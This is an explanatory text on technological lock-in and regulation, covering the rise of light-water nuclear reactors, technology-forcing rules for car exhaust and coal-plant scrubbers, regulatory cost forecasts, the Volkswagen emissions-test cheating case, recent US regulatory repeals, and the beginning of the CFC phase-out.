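| 32 | 59 | 53 |

The newer design costs less than the older one when the same number of each has been built. But if it arrives after builders have finished sixteen of the older plants, a utility will pay 66 for the older design rather than 90 for the newer one. A maker who sold the newer design at 66 would lose about 67 in total on the first seven plants, more than the price of one plant. If utilities bought sixteen more of the older design in the meantime, its cost would fall to 59, and the newer design would match that only after sixteen plants.

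A design can also dominate because it is better. If the newcomer's first plant had cost 110, it would have been more expensive at every stage and would have lost even if both designs had started together. The sales figures would look much the same in either case. Telling the cases apart requires knowing how the losing design would have performed with equal experience, and nobody has built enough of it to find out. That leaves indirect evidence, such as the reasons for the winner's lead and the experience of countries that began with a different design.

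### Light water, gas and heavy water

A reactor gets its heat from splitting uranium atoms, which release neutrons that split more atoms. Most reactors need a *moderator* to slow the neutrons, because slow ones split uranium more easily. A *coolant* carries the heat away to make steam for a turbine.

A *light-water reactor* uses ordinary water both to slow the neutrons and to carry away the heat. Water absorbs some of the neutrons, so the fuel must be *enriched*, which means raising the share of the easily split kind of uranium from 0.7 per cent to a few per cent. In a pressurised water reactor (PWR), high pressure keeps the water liquid, and this water heats a second circuit, where the steam forms. In a boiling water reactor, the water boils in the core.

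A *gas-cooled reactor* usually has a graphite moderator and uses carbon dioxide or helium as its coolant. Britain's early Magnox power stations were of this kind and ran on natural uranium. Its later advanced gas-cooled reactor (AGR) runs hotter on slightly enriched fuel. A *heavy-water reactor*, such as Canada's Candu, uses water made with a heavier form of hydrogen. *Revisiting the UK's nuclear AGR programme*, a post on the blog Soft Machines, explains that heavy water is expensive to make but absorbs far fewer neutrons than ordinary water, so the reactor can do without an enrichment plant.

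### What "safer" meant

Operators can stop the chain reaction in seconds, but the fuel keeps producing heat from radioactive decay. This heat is about 6 or 7 per cent of full power at first and roughly 1.5 per cent after an hour. If nothing removes it, the fuel melts. The designs differ in how much heat the core produces per unit of volume and in what can absorb that heat when the pumps stop.

| Design | Approximate heat per liter of core | What can absorb heat when the pumps stop | A weakness of its own |
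|---|---|---|---|
| PWR | 100 kilowatts | water, which can boil away or leak out | hot fuel casings react with steam to make hydrogen |
| Candu | 12 kilowatts | a tank of cool heavy water around the fuel tubes | power rises if the coolant boils |
| AGR | 3 kilowatts | more than 1,000 tonnes of graphite | hot graphite reacts with air or steam |

A rough calculation shows how much this can slow the heating. An hour after shutdown, a large PWR still produces about 50 megawatts of heat. If the core had lost all its water, that would warm its 100 tonnes of fuel by about 100 degrees Celsius a minute. An AGR with half the power would produce about 22 megawatts, which would warm its graphite by only about 50 degrees an hour if the heat spread evenly through it. The gas has to keep circulating to spread the heat, but some circulation can continue without pumps because hot gas rises.

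*Active cooling* depends on pumps and the electricity to run them. The light-water plants of the 1960s and 1970s relied on it heavily because they could overheat soon after losing their water. But the water also makes them safer because it is the moderator, so the chain reaction stops if it boils away. In the Soviet reactor at Chernobyl, which used graphite as the moderator and water as the coolant, boiling increased the power until the reactor ran out of control in 1986. Graphite has risks of its own, and an air-cooled graphite reactor at Windscale in England caught fire in 1957.

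The rivals also had drawbacks unrelated to melting fuel. Operators can refuel many gas-cooled and heavy-water reactors while they are running, which makes it easier to remove plutonium at the right moment for use in weapons. British gas-cooled stations lacked the sealed containment building that kept in most of the radioactive material at Three Mile Island, the American plant where a PWR's core partly melted in 1979. The case that gas-cooled reactors were safer is strong for loss-of-coolant accidents but much weaker for overall safety.

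### Cowan's argument

The economist Robin Cowan argued in *Nuclear Power Reactors: A Study in Technological Lock-in* (1990) that light water won because of the order of events and was probably not the best choice for power stations. His argument begins with submarines, for which Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the US Navy's reactor program, developed a light water reactor, the PWR, and a reactor cooled by liquid sodium. A submarine needs a small reactor, and the Navy had plenty of enriched uranium, so the PWR's drawbacks hardly mattered. The PWR first ran in a land-based prototype in 1953 and powered the submarine *Nautilus* in 1955. The sodium reactor went into the *Seawolf* but was less reliable, according to an article on lock-in in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International.

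President Eisenhower promised peaceful uses of atomic energy in 1953, and adapting the naval reactor was the quickest way to build a civilian plant. The result was the Shippingport plant in Pennsylvania, which opened in 1957. Soft Machines calls it wholly uneconomic as a source of energy, but it gave the reactor maker Westinghouse experience that makers of other designs lacked.

Cowan's third premise is that public money extended this lead. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, paid for research and supplied fuel, and Congress capped the owners' liability for accidents. *Innovation Pathway Study* (Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues, 2016), which contractors wrote for the US Department of Energy, reports that the Commission accounted for about a fifth of all federal research spending just after the war and spent around 40 per cent of its research budget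 on reactors. This premise is weaker than the first two, because the Commission also paid for experimental reactors cooled by sodium, organic liquids, heavy water and helium.

In 1963 General Electric offered a boiling water reactor at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, on a *turnkey* contract, which fixed the price of the finished plant in advance. Westinghouse soon followed. The two firms lost heavily on about fourteen such plants, but utilities took the low prices as a sign of what nuclear power cost. In the year and a half after the offers ended, utilities ordered 44 more plants without a fixed price. They had ordered 70 gigawatts of reactors, the capacity of about 70 large plants, before the first full-scale commercial ones were running.

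Finally, light-water reactors spread to Europe. A 1958 agreement between the United States and the European Atomic Energy Community offered loans and guaranteed fuel for American-type reactors. France, which had developed its own gas-cooled design, gave it up for light water in 1969. By then, makers of other reactors were competing against companies with dozens of orders on both sides of the Atlantic.

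These premises make a good case that the lead of light-water reactors had little to do with their merits as power stations. They don't show that another design would have been better with the same help, so the head start may not have caused any loss.

### Did the rivals have a fair trial?

Gillespie and colleagues think the rivals failed in the United States mainly because light-water reactors were the most economical and reliable in the Commission's experiments and demonstration plants. A plant at Piqua, Ohio, cooled by an organic liquid, started so late that the Commission gave up the concept in 1963, the year the plant began running. At Hallam, Nebraska, a reactor with a graphite moderator and sodium coolant had equipment failures, and the Commission abandoned that design in 1964. The Fermi plant near Detroit was cooled by sodium and had no moderator, and part of its core melted in 1966.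 The heavy-water projects were late and had trouble operating.

Cowan's theory also predicts that the alternative designs would fail, because the Navy had already found many of the faults in the pressurised water design and nobody had done this for the others. Most of the alternatives got only one small commercial demonstration each. Some light water plants failed too. The Pathfinder plant in South Dakota, which tried to heat its steam further inside the reactor, never entered commercial operation. The Atomic Energy Commission also reduced the number of designs before utilities could choose among them in an open market.

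The poor record of sodium-cooled reactors is harder to blame on a short trial. Britain worked on them for more than thirty years, but according to Soft Machines, its prototype at Dounreay in Scotland never reached half its intended output. Sodium plants in other countries also had leaks and fires. For sodium, then, real disadvantages in the design are a better-supported explanation than lock-in.

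Canada's experience suggests the opposite for heavy water. Canada had no enrichment plant, so it had a reason to persist with its heavy-water reactor, the Candu. A public utility in Ontario bought the early commercial units, which worked, and Canada exported the design to South Korea, Romania, Argentina and China. A heavy-water reactor could evidently become a dependable commercial product once someone paid for the early plants. The Candu never displaced light-water reactors outside Canada, but by the 1970s it was competing with a much larger industry.

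### Britain's gas-cooled reactors

Britain began with a lead in gas-cooled reactors. Its first reactors made plutonium for bombs, and because the country had no enrichment plant yet, they had to use natural uranium with a graphite moderator. The Magnox power stations were developed from that work. In 1964 the government asked for bids based on either the advanced gas-cooled reactor (AGR) or American water-cooled reactors. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Development in the United Kingdom*, the electricity board wanted the American technology, while the state's atomic energy authority wanted its own. The authority won, and in May 1965 the Minister of Power called the AGR "the greatest breakthrough of all time".

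Construction of the first AGR station, Dungeness B, began that year and ended in 1983 at four times its budget. Nuclear Engineering International attributes this to complex designs, changes to safety requirements during construction, and a political decision to split the work among three companies, each with its own version. Each company started from its own first plant, which prevented most of the learning in the invented example. The later stations went better. Torness in Scotland took eight years, as did Britain's first PWR, at Sizewell, and Soft Machines notes that Torness's 1980 budget of £1.1 billion was not very different from Sizewell's final cost.

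The program is therefore weak evidence of what a standardised AGR would have cost, but it does show that officials can lock a country into an expensive design even when market forces play little part. On 25 January 1978, the Energy Secretary, Tony Benn, told Parliament that the government would drop a British heavy-water design, order two more AGR stations and develop the PWR only as an option for the 1980s. According to Hansard (1978), the official record of Parliament, he thought it irresponsible to write off decades of experience with gas and order a system Britain had never developed to its own safety standards. He also weighed the suppliers' interests. Boilermakers stood to get 25 to 30 per cent of the business, while Rolls-Royce, which built submarine PWRs and was lobbying for a civilian version, stood to get only 2 or 3 per cent.

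Safety was part of the reason Britain preferred gas-cooled reactors. Alan Cottrell, a metallurgist who was the government's chief scientific adviser in the early 1970s, feared that a PWR's steel pressure vessel might crack. Nuclear inspectors concluded in 1977 that safety was no fundamental obstacle to a PWR in Britain, and Sizewell B, a PWR, began generating in 1995. Its designers gave it more backup cooling equipment than the American plant it was based on.

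### Safety equipment and rising cost

From 1963 on, regulators and manufacturers added safety equipment to light-water reactors, often after an accident. In 1975 a worker checking for air leaks with a candle at Browns Ferry in Alabama set fire to cables that controlled cooling equipment. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over regulation that year, later required plants to keep backup cables away from the main ones. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a valve stuck open, and operators who misread their instruments cut back the emergency cooling water. About half the core melted. The NRC then ordered better instruments, more training and changes to plants, including some still under construction.

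After the 2011 tsunami flooded the backup generators at Fukushima in Japan, three cores melted and hydrogen explosions wrecked the reactor buildings. American plants responded by buying portable pumps and generators and storing them where a flood or earthquake was unlikely to destroy them. These are add-on devices, as the first section uses the term, because they reduce the risk without changing its cause, a compact core that overheats quickly without water.

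Meanwhile, the plants became much more expensive. A 1986 government analysis that Gillespie and colleagues cite compared utilities' expected and actual spending per kilowatt of capacity.

| Construction began | Estimate at the start (dollars) | Final cost (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 298 | 623 |
| 1970–71 | 404 | 1,407 |
| 1974–75 | 615 | 2,346 |

The analysis adjusted costs for inflation but left out at least 26 unfinished plants, including some of the slowest to build. Using later data, Gillespie and colleagues estimated that costs rose 440 per cent between the first and last of these periods, but they could not determine how much of the rise came from safety rules. Utilities were also ordering larger reactors, hoping for economies of scale. A reactor 25 per cent larger would have cost 12 per cent less per kilowatt if construction time had stayed the same, but it took 18 per cent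 longer to build, and the delay added more to the cost than the larger size saved.

The idea that learning kept light water ahead fits this history poorly, because costs rose with experience. Some learning did occur within firms. Utilities that managed their own construction had costs about 35 per cent lower, but half of the 61 utilities that owned nuclear plants bought only one reactor. Accumulated knowledge of how light-water reactors behave, along with the fuel factories and regulations designed for them, probably did more to keep rivals out than any fall in price. Higher costs did not help other designs either, because American utilities stopped ordering reactors of any kind and built coal plants instead.

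Reactor makers eventually redesigned light-water reactors to use *passive cooling*, in which gravity, evaporation and the natural rise of hot water remove heat without pumps. Westinghouse's AP1000 has tanks of water above the reactor and can keep its core cool for three days without operators or outside electricity. This removes much of the safety advantage that gas-cooled reactors once had, but the AP1000 has so far been very expensive for American buyers. Two AP1000s at the Vogtle plant in Georgia entered service in 2023 and 2024, seven years late and at a total cost of over $30 billion, more than twice the original estimate.

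### Non-water reactors in 2026

Light-water reactors make up more than four-fifths of the world's power reactors in 2026. The most direct test of the alternative is in China, where a plant at Shidao Bay with two helium-cooled reactors began commercial operation in December 2023. Earlier that year, engineers cut off the cooling to each reactor while it was producing 200 megawatts of heat, and both cooled down naturally, without emergency systems. Reactors have to be small to cool this way, and the two together produce about 200 megawatts of electricity, a fifth of the output of one large pressurized-water reactor. Russia runs two large sodium-cooled power reactors, the older since 1980.

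No commercial non-water reactor has operated in the United States since Fort St. Vrain, a helium-cooled plant in Colorado, closed in 1989 after years of water leaks. In December 2023 the NRC gave Kairos Power a permit to build a small test reactor in Tennessee that will be cooled by molten salt and produce no electricity. TerraPower began work on the non-nuclear parts of a sodium-cooled plant in Wyoming in June 2024, and the NRC's staff completed the safety review for its construction permit in December 2025. The plant will also need a separate operating license. X-energy and the chemical company Dow applied in 2025 to build four helium-cooled reactors at a factory in Texas.

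The reviews are difficult partly because the NRC wrote its rules for light-water reactors. An emergency pump that a PWR needs may be unnecessary in a reactor that cools itself, so the applicant has to justify leaving it out. A 2019 law told the NRC to write licensing rules suitable for any kind of reactor by the end of 2027.

Fuel is a harder problem. Many of the new designs need uranium enriched to between 5 and 20 per cent, while today's plants use fuel enriched to less than 5 per cent. In 2022 Russia was the only commercial supplier of the more enriched fuel, and after it invaded Ukraine, TerraPower postponed its plant by at least two years because it could not get fuel. The Department of Energy has estimated that American developers could need more than 40 tonnes of the more enriched fuel by 2030. Centrus, the company producing it in Ohio under a government contract, had delivered 0.9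 tonnes by mid-2025.

Enrichment firms don't want to build capacity for reactors that may never open, and utilities don't want to order reactors without a fuel supply. As in the invented example, someone has to bear the early losses. According to *Interim Progress on Two White Papers Supporting Advanced Reactor Commercialization* (2016), from the electric utilities' research institute, EPRI, success will probably require partnerships between government and industry like those that launched the first reactors. The Department of Energy has begun by buying the new fuel and allocating it to developers.

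## Rules that demand what industry cannot yet do: car exhaust and power-plant smoke

A government can cover the early losses of a safer design, as it does when it buys fuel for new reactors. It can also order an industry to meet a standard and leave the companies to find a design and pay for the learning. A *technology-forcing rule* sets a standard that industry cannot yet meet when the rule passes. The railroad coupler law of 1893 does not qualify, because railroads could already buy couplers that worked. *Experiments in technology forcing* (Gerard and Lave, 2007) compares two rules that do, the government's 1969 attempt to require airbags and the limits on car exhaust that Congress set in 1970.

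A firm that receives such an order can spend money on engineers to meet it or on lawyers to escape it. Suppose that meeting the standard would cost 100, and that missing it would cost 1,000 if the government enforced the deadline. The engineers are worth hiring if the firm thinks the chance of enforcement is above 10 per cent. A heavier penalty lowers that threshold, but it also makes enforcement less likely if it is heavy enough to close factories, because governments hesitate to impose such penalties. The threat is credible only if the deadline is firm, the government would really use the penalty, and officials can judge a firm's claim that the standard is impossible to meet. Officials have little evidence against that claim when every firm makes it, but a single firm that meets the standard can discredit it.

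### The Clean Air Act of 1970

In the early 1960s, California at first would require exhaust controls on new cars only after inventors had shown it devices that worked. Independent firms did so in 1964. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, the carmakers then announced engine changes that let them avoid using the devices, and the independent firms left the field. A 1965 federal law also based its limits on what was already feasible. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four big carmakers. According to the history website Pop History Dig, it alleged that for sixteen years none of them would introduce a new pollution control unless the others agreed. The carmakers settled without a trial.

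Phil Myers, president of the Society of Automotive Engineers, wrote in 1970 that individual customers would not pay more for a cleaner car, so regulation had to shape the market (Johnson, *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile*).

That December, Congress required 1975 cars to emit at least 90 per cent less unburned fuel (hydrocarbons) and carbon monoxide than the 1970 limits allowed. Nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, had to fall by as much by 1976. The law let carmakers choose the technology, and the National Academies' *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) notes that in 1970 it was not clear how they would meet the limits. The penalty was up to $10,000 a car, more than twice the price of a typical new one. Ford had told Congress that with the technology it knew, it could not keep making cars after 1 January 1975, according to an article published by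 Resilience.

The best prospect was the *catalytic converter*, a canister in the exhaust pipe that holds a ceramic material coated with a little platinum or a similar metal. As hot exhaust flows over the metal, unburned fuel and carbon monoxide combine with oxygen to form water and carbon dioxide. The metal speeds up these reactions without being used up, as long as the gasoline is unleaded.

The law allowed the head of the EPA to postpone the 1975 limits by one year if companies had tried in good faith and shown that the technology was not available. Five companies applied in the spring of 1972. The federal appeals court decision *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (D.C. Cir. 1973) describes how the agency judged their applications. The agency had results from 500 test cars, 116 of them run by makers of catalysts and other controls. Only one car had met both limits, and none had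 driven the 50,000 miles that the law treated as a car's useful life. EPA staff adjusted the figures for wear, traces of lead in the fuel and differences between prototypes and production cars, and assumed that owners would replace the converter once. The head of the EPA, William Ruckelshaus, then ruled that the companies had not proved their case.

The agency had trouble getting better information partly because the settlement of the 1969 lawsuit barred the carmakers from sharing research on emissions controls (Vinsel, *Establishing the State of the Art*).

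The companies sued. In February 1973 the court agreed that the agency could predict progress without waiting for a finished device, but sent the decision back because the prediction needed firmer support. The court thought wrongly refusing the delay was a greater risk than wrongly granting it, because a refusal could stop production in an industry that, with its products, supported about 28 per cent of non-farm workers, while a delay would mean another year of dirtier cars. The $10,000 penalty had become hard to use for the reason the example above suggests.

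Ruckelshaus's second decision, reprinted in the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973), gave the companies their extra year but set interim limits. The limits for California, about a tenth of the national market, were strict enough to require converters on all new passenger cars there.

| Grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
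|---|---|---|---|
| Car without controls | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
| National limit, 1974 | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| Interim national limit, 1975 | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| Interim California limit, 1975 | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| Original limit for 1975 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 3.1 |

He worried mainly about mass production. If every maker had to fit an unfamiliar part to every model at once, a shortage of materials or a badly machined component could stop assembly lines across the country. A year in California would expose such problems while most of the industry kept running.

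### Honda's engine and GM's converter

Two Japanese firms had already weakened the claim that the limits could not be met. Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate, pointed out in *I Think I Can't, I Think I Can't…* that cars from Honda and Toyo Kogyo, the maker of Mazda, had easily met the 1975 limits in EPA tests. Honda's engine had a small extra chamber where a spark lit a fuel-rich mixture. The flame then spread into the main cylinder and burned a much thinner mixture, leaving so little fuel and carbon monoxide in the exhaust that the car needed no converter. When American carmakers replied that the design suited only small cars, Honda modified a Chevrolet Impala, and the EPA found that it also met the limits.

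Honda had disproved the carmakers' claim that no car could meet the limits, but the companies also claimed that the industry could not build enough such cars by the deadline. Ruckelshaus found that nobody seriously disputed this second claim for engines of a new type. Replacing the whole industry's engines meant building new factories, whereas a converter was an add-on device.

Like every other carmaker, GM had said that catalysts were not ready for all 1975 cars, though GM and Ford were less pessimistic than the rest and had proposed starting in California. GM then put converters on nearly all its 1975 cars nationwide, although Ruckelshaus thought most models could meet the national interim limits without them. Because the converter cleaned the exhaust after it left the engine, GM's engineers could retune the engine to run more smoothly and use less fuel, which mattered to buyers after the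 1973 oil embargo. This private benefit helps explain why GM, the largest carmaker, went further than the law required.

By 1975 the government had delayed the original limits three times, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Panel in House Sets Compromise On Car Exhaust*, and carmakers were offering 40 per cent better mileage by the end of the decade in return for a delay until 1982. In 1977 Congress set deadlines of 1980 for hydrocarbons and 1981 for carbon monoxide, and loosened the limit for nitrogen oxides. To meet the 1981 limits, carmakers introduced the three-way converter, which also breaks down nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and oxygen. It works only if the engine gets almost exactly the right mix of air and fuel, so it needed an oxygen sensor and electronic controls that few cars had in 1970.

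The limits took effect five years late for hydrocarbons and six years late for carbon monoxide. The carmakers were right that they could not meet the first deadline across their whole range, but wrong if they meant that they could not make the cuts at all. Carlson (2026), a law professor, says in *California declared war on smog in the 1970s* that cars are now 99 per cent cleaner than in 1970. They seem unlikely to have become so clean without a rule, because the earlier approach had produced little and buyers gained almost nothing from cleaner exhaust from their own cars.

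### Scrubbers on power plants

The same 1970 law covered coal-burning power plants, which emit sulfur dioxide, a gas that irritates the lungs and causes acid rain. A *scrubber* sprays the smoke with water and, usually, limestone to bind the gas. London power stations used scrubbers from 1926, but American plants had only three units in 1971 (Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell, 2005, *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation*).

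That year the EPA set a limit for new plants, and utilities sued, arguing that nobody had adequately demonstrated scrubbers. They had a point, because early scrubbers corroded badly and clogged with mineral deposits. Some plants had to shut a unit down after a few days so that workers could clear it with shovels, jackhammers or dynamite. One utility needed about forty people per shift to service a single module.

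The EPA paid for three prototype scrubbers at a power plant of the government-owned Tennessee Valley Authority, partly to defend its rule in court. The number of American scrubber suppliers grew from one to sixteen during the 1970s. Utilities began to replace the boiler crews that had run the scrubbers with chemists and specially trained operators. In 1979 the EPA required new plants to remove 70 to 90 per cent of their sulfur dioxide, depending on the coal.

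Taylor and colleagues examined records from 88 plants with at least twelve years of experience. Each time the total power generated with scrubbers doubled, the cost of operating and maintaining them fell by 17 per cent, so three doublings would cut it by more than 40 per cent. The cost of building a standard scrubber halved in about twenty years, and by 1989 the best scrubbers removed 95 per cent of the sulphur dioxide.

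The three researchers counted patents to find out whether rules or research money had prompted these improvements. Inventors had filed no more than four relevant American patents a year before the late 1960s, despite public research funding since 1955. After 1970 the number never fell below 76. In a set of 2,681 patents, the timing of new laws and standards, and of one bill that failed, explained 39 per cent of the variation, while public research spending explained 4 per cent. This comparison probably undervalues public research. The government's prototypes may have led to few patents, but Taylor and colleagues call the site key to the scrubbers now used around the world.

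Patents are also only a rough guide to quality. David Popp's *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* uses data from individual plants and finds that patents from before 1990 made scrubbers cheaper to run, but finds little evidence that they made scrubbers remove more pollution. This is plausible under a fixed standard, because a utility gained nothing by removing more than the required percentage.

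Because the rule applied only to new or heavily modified plants, utilities had a reason to keep old ones running, and they bought fewer scrubbers than suppliers had expected. The rule also ended most research into washing sulfur out of coal before burning, because washing removed less than 30 per cent of the sulfur and could no longer meet the standard. Even a technology-forcing rule that lets firms choose their method may exclude cheaper but less thorough ones.

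### Predicted and actual costs

Converters and scrubbers could be unusual successes. In *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999) looked for every rule with both a detailed government cost forecast and a detailed study of what happened, and found 25, mostly American environmental and workplace rules. They counted a forecast as accurate if the later figure fell within the forecast's stated margin of error or within 25 per cent of the forecast.

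| Forecast of | Too high | Accurate | Too low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution or exposure reduced | 9 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Cost per unit of reduction | 12 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Total cost | 12 | 5 | 2 | 6 |

Total costs came in below the forecast six times as often as above it. Some rules cost less because they achieved less than planned. Spending on a 1976 rule for coke ovens, for example, was far below the forecast mainly because many firms did not fully comply. Cost per unit is a better test, and the EPA's forecasts of it were too high for three rules, too low for four and accurate for four. The clearest overestimates were for rules that used tradable permits or fees, where forecasts were too high in seven cases out of eight.

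Congress introduced tradable permits for sulfur dioxide in 1990. Industry had predicted costs of up to $1,500 a ton, but permits later sold for about $150. Forecasters had assumed that scrubbers would remove 80 to 85 per cent of the gas, whereas typical units removed about 95 per cent. They had also underestimated how much low-sulfur coal old boilers could burn, and cheaper rail transport, unrelated to the rule, had made that coal attractive.

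Harrington and colleagues left out industry's own forecasts because companies may exaggerate strategically. They cite an older comparison in which the EPA's forecasts of capital spending ranged from 26 per cent too low to 156 per cent too high, and industry's overestimates were somewhat larger. Their sample is small and contains only rules that someone chose to study afterwards. Delay may also have lowered some actual costs, since firms could use the extra time to find cheaper methods. Forecasts of benefits can also be wrong. The Cato Institute, which generally favors less regulation, reports that a later project by the same research organisation found benefits overestimated for 10 of 22 rules or requirements and underestimated for six.

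### Can strict rules pay for themselves?

In 1991 Michael Porter, a Harvard business professor, argued that tough environmental standards could make firms more competitive. The weak form of this *Porter hypothesis* is that well-designed rules make firms innovate. The strong form adds that the innovations save firms at least as much as compliance costs them. The strong form implies that firms were overlooking profitable improvements until a rule forced them to search for them, much as many mill owners overlooked sprinklers until their insurers insisted.

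Statistical evidence on the weak form is mixed. Taylor and colleagues describe one study that found no link between industries' spending on pollution control and their patents, and another that found both rising, about two years apart. Their own evidence on scrubbers supports the weak form but counts against the strong one. Customers did not buy electricity because the plant had a scrubber, so a scrubber remained a cost to the utility however cheap it became.

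If the strong form were generally true, spending on pollution control would not raise a firm's total costs. Harrington and colleagues cite a study of eleven industries in which each reported dollar of such spending raised total costs by about 80 cents on average, so firms recovered about a fifth of the money elsewhere in production. A study of steelmaking found that total costs rose by up to $12 per reported dollar. The two estimates are too far apart for either to be a safe basis for a general figure, but both contradict the strong form.

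Strict rules can also fail. In 1990 California ordered the large carmakers to make 2 per cent of the cars they sold there emission-free by 1998, which in practice meant electric cars. A paper published by the National Academies calls this overreach, because the makers could not build such cars at a reasonable price and the state had to scale the rule back. Unlike catalysts, batteries were too far from ready for eight years of pressure to make them succeed.

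### Volkswagen and the test

Ford and GM told the government openly that they could not comply, but Volkswagen, facing a strict limit in the 2000s, falsely claimed that it complied. It wanted to sell diesel cars in the United States, where the limit for nitrogen oxides was 0.07 grams per mile, about a quarter of what Europe then allowed. The company admitted in a 2017 plea agreement that its engineers had realised they could not meet the limit with a diesel engine that enough Americans would want to buy. Trapping the gas used extra fuel, and neutralising it with a urea solution required a tank that someone had to refill.

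Volkswagen's engineers installed a *defeat device*, which weakens a vehicle's pollution controls in normal driving but not during the official test. Government laboratories test cars on rollers, following a published pattern of speeds. The software recognised the test from signs such as speed, running time and steering-wheel position, and turned the controls fully on.

In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University measured the exhaust of three diesel cars on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. A BMW generally stayed near or below the limit, so compliance was possible for a maker willing to pay for it. In September 2015 the EPA publicly accused Volkswagen of using software to cheat emissions tests, and the company admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had it. Fines, refunds and repairs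 have cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion.

A penalty that large did not deter the company, presumably because its managers thought they would never have to pay it. The cars had passed every official test for six years. Seven makers of truck engines had already settled similar charges with the American government in 1998. Customers had no reason to complain, because they could not see nitrogen oxides and most of the harm fell on other people. Strict limits made cheating more profitable, and it was easy because the test was predictable. Since 2017 the European Union has also tested new models on the road.

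### The repeals of 2025 and 2026

Firms invest in meeting a future standard only if they expect it to last, and the United States has recently withdrawn several. California may set stricter limits for cars than the federal government if the EPA grants a waiver, and seventeen other states follow at least some of its standards. In June 2025 Congress cancelled three waivers, including the one for a rule that would have ended sales of new gasoline-only cars by 2035. Mondaq's *District Court Enjoins EPA From Reclassifying California's Clean Air Act Waivers* (2026) reports that the EPA tried to let Congress cancel four more the same way, and that a judge ordered it to stop in September 2026. Congress also reduced the fines for missing federal fuel-economy standards to zero in July 2025.

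On 12 February 2026 the EPA withdrew its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, along with all federal greenhouse gas limits for new vehicles. Limits on traditional pollutants remain, so new gasoline cars still need catalytic converters (Jones, 2026, *EPA Endangerment Rescission Rewrites Vehicle Rules*). The agency claims the change will save more than $1.3 trillion, while health groups expect more pollution (Jones, 2026, *EPA Emissions Repeal*). The savings figure is a forecast, like the ones Harrington and colleagues checked. Massachusetts, California and other states have sued, and the case was still pending on 19 November 2026 (Jones, 2026, *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests*).

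In September the EPA also repealed part of its 2024 carbon rule for power plants. The rule had required some plants to capture 90 per cent of their carbon dioxide, with a 2032 deadline for new gas turbines that run most of the time. National Law Review's *EPA Partially Repeals Power Plant Carbon Rules* (2026) explains that the agency dropped these requirements largely because it now considers carbon capture too costly and unproven. Utilities made much the same objection to scrubbers in the 1970s, and the agency responded by building prototypes. The repeal took effect on 16 November 2026, and the EPA has proposed removing the remaining greenhouse gas limits for power plants.

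## Producers with a substitute to sell: the end of CFCs

The scrubber rules of the 1970s made money for the firms that built scrubbers, but the utilities that had to buy them gained nothing. Some makers of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), by contrast, could also make the replacement.

A firm has a *producer's interest in regulation* when it can make the more expensive substitute and would earn more if a common rule removed the cheap product. Suppose a firm sells 100 tonnes of a chemical a year and earns a profit of only 5 a tonne because several rivals make the same thing. Its safer substitute costs far more to make, so nobody buys it. If a rule bans the old chemical and only three firms know how to make the new one, each might earn a profit of 50 a tonne. The firm would then earn more than before if it sold more than 10 tonnes of the substitute a year. A small rival that can't make the substitute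 would lose its business.

A firm may support a rule because it has a substitute to sell or because evidence has convinced it that its product does harm. It will probably give the same public reason in either case, so the timing of its support and its later conduct are better clues to its motive. A firm convinced by evidence is likely to start supporting the rule when the evidence changes, even if it has nothing else to sell, and to accept limits on its substitute if that also proves harmful. A firm that wants to sell its substitute is likely to start supporting the rule when the market or the law makes the substitute profitable, and to resist limits on it. A company can have both motives.

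### What CFCs did

In 1928 Thomas Midgley and two colleagues at GM identified CFCs as refrigerants. CFCs were themselves a safer replacement for the other refrigerants of the time, which could poison people or catch fire. DuPont sold them as Freon. Manufacturers later used them to propel aerosol sprays, blow plastic foam and clean circuit boards.

CFCs are so stable that they drift unchanged into the stratosphere, the layer of air that holds most of Earth's ozone. There, ultraviolet light breaks off a chlorine atom, which turns ozone into ordinary oxygen without being used up. Ozone blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, which causes skin cancer and cataracts. The two most common CFCs last about 55 and 140 years in the air, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018),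 a history by people who helped run the ozone treaty. Almost all the harm from one refrigerator's CFCs therefore falls on people other than its owner, many of them not yet born.

### The aerosol ban and DuPont's first search for substitutes

Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, warned in 1974 that CFCs could deplete the ozone layer. DuPont then had more than half of American CFC capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. The company asked Congress to wait two or three years for more research, and pledged to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat (Maxwell and Briscoe 1997, *There's Money in the Air*).

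Consumers acted before Congress did. Some boycotted CFC sprays, and in 1975 the household-products company SC Johnson announced that it would drop CFCs and advertised the decision. By the time the government banned nonessential CFC aerosols in 1978, almost every American company had switched. The usual replacements, hydrocarbons such as propane and butane, were cheaper than CFCs, so this episode is weak evidence about whether a costlier design can win.

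The ban hurt DuPont, though. It left American makers with spare capacity, and the real price of CFCs stayed flat for more than a decade. European governments mostly rejected a ban, and their producers kept selling CFCs for aerosols. Maxwell and Briscoe cite an estimate that American makers lost 20 per cent of the world market. DuPont had learned that firms can lose business when a rule binds only their own country's producers.

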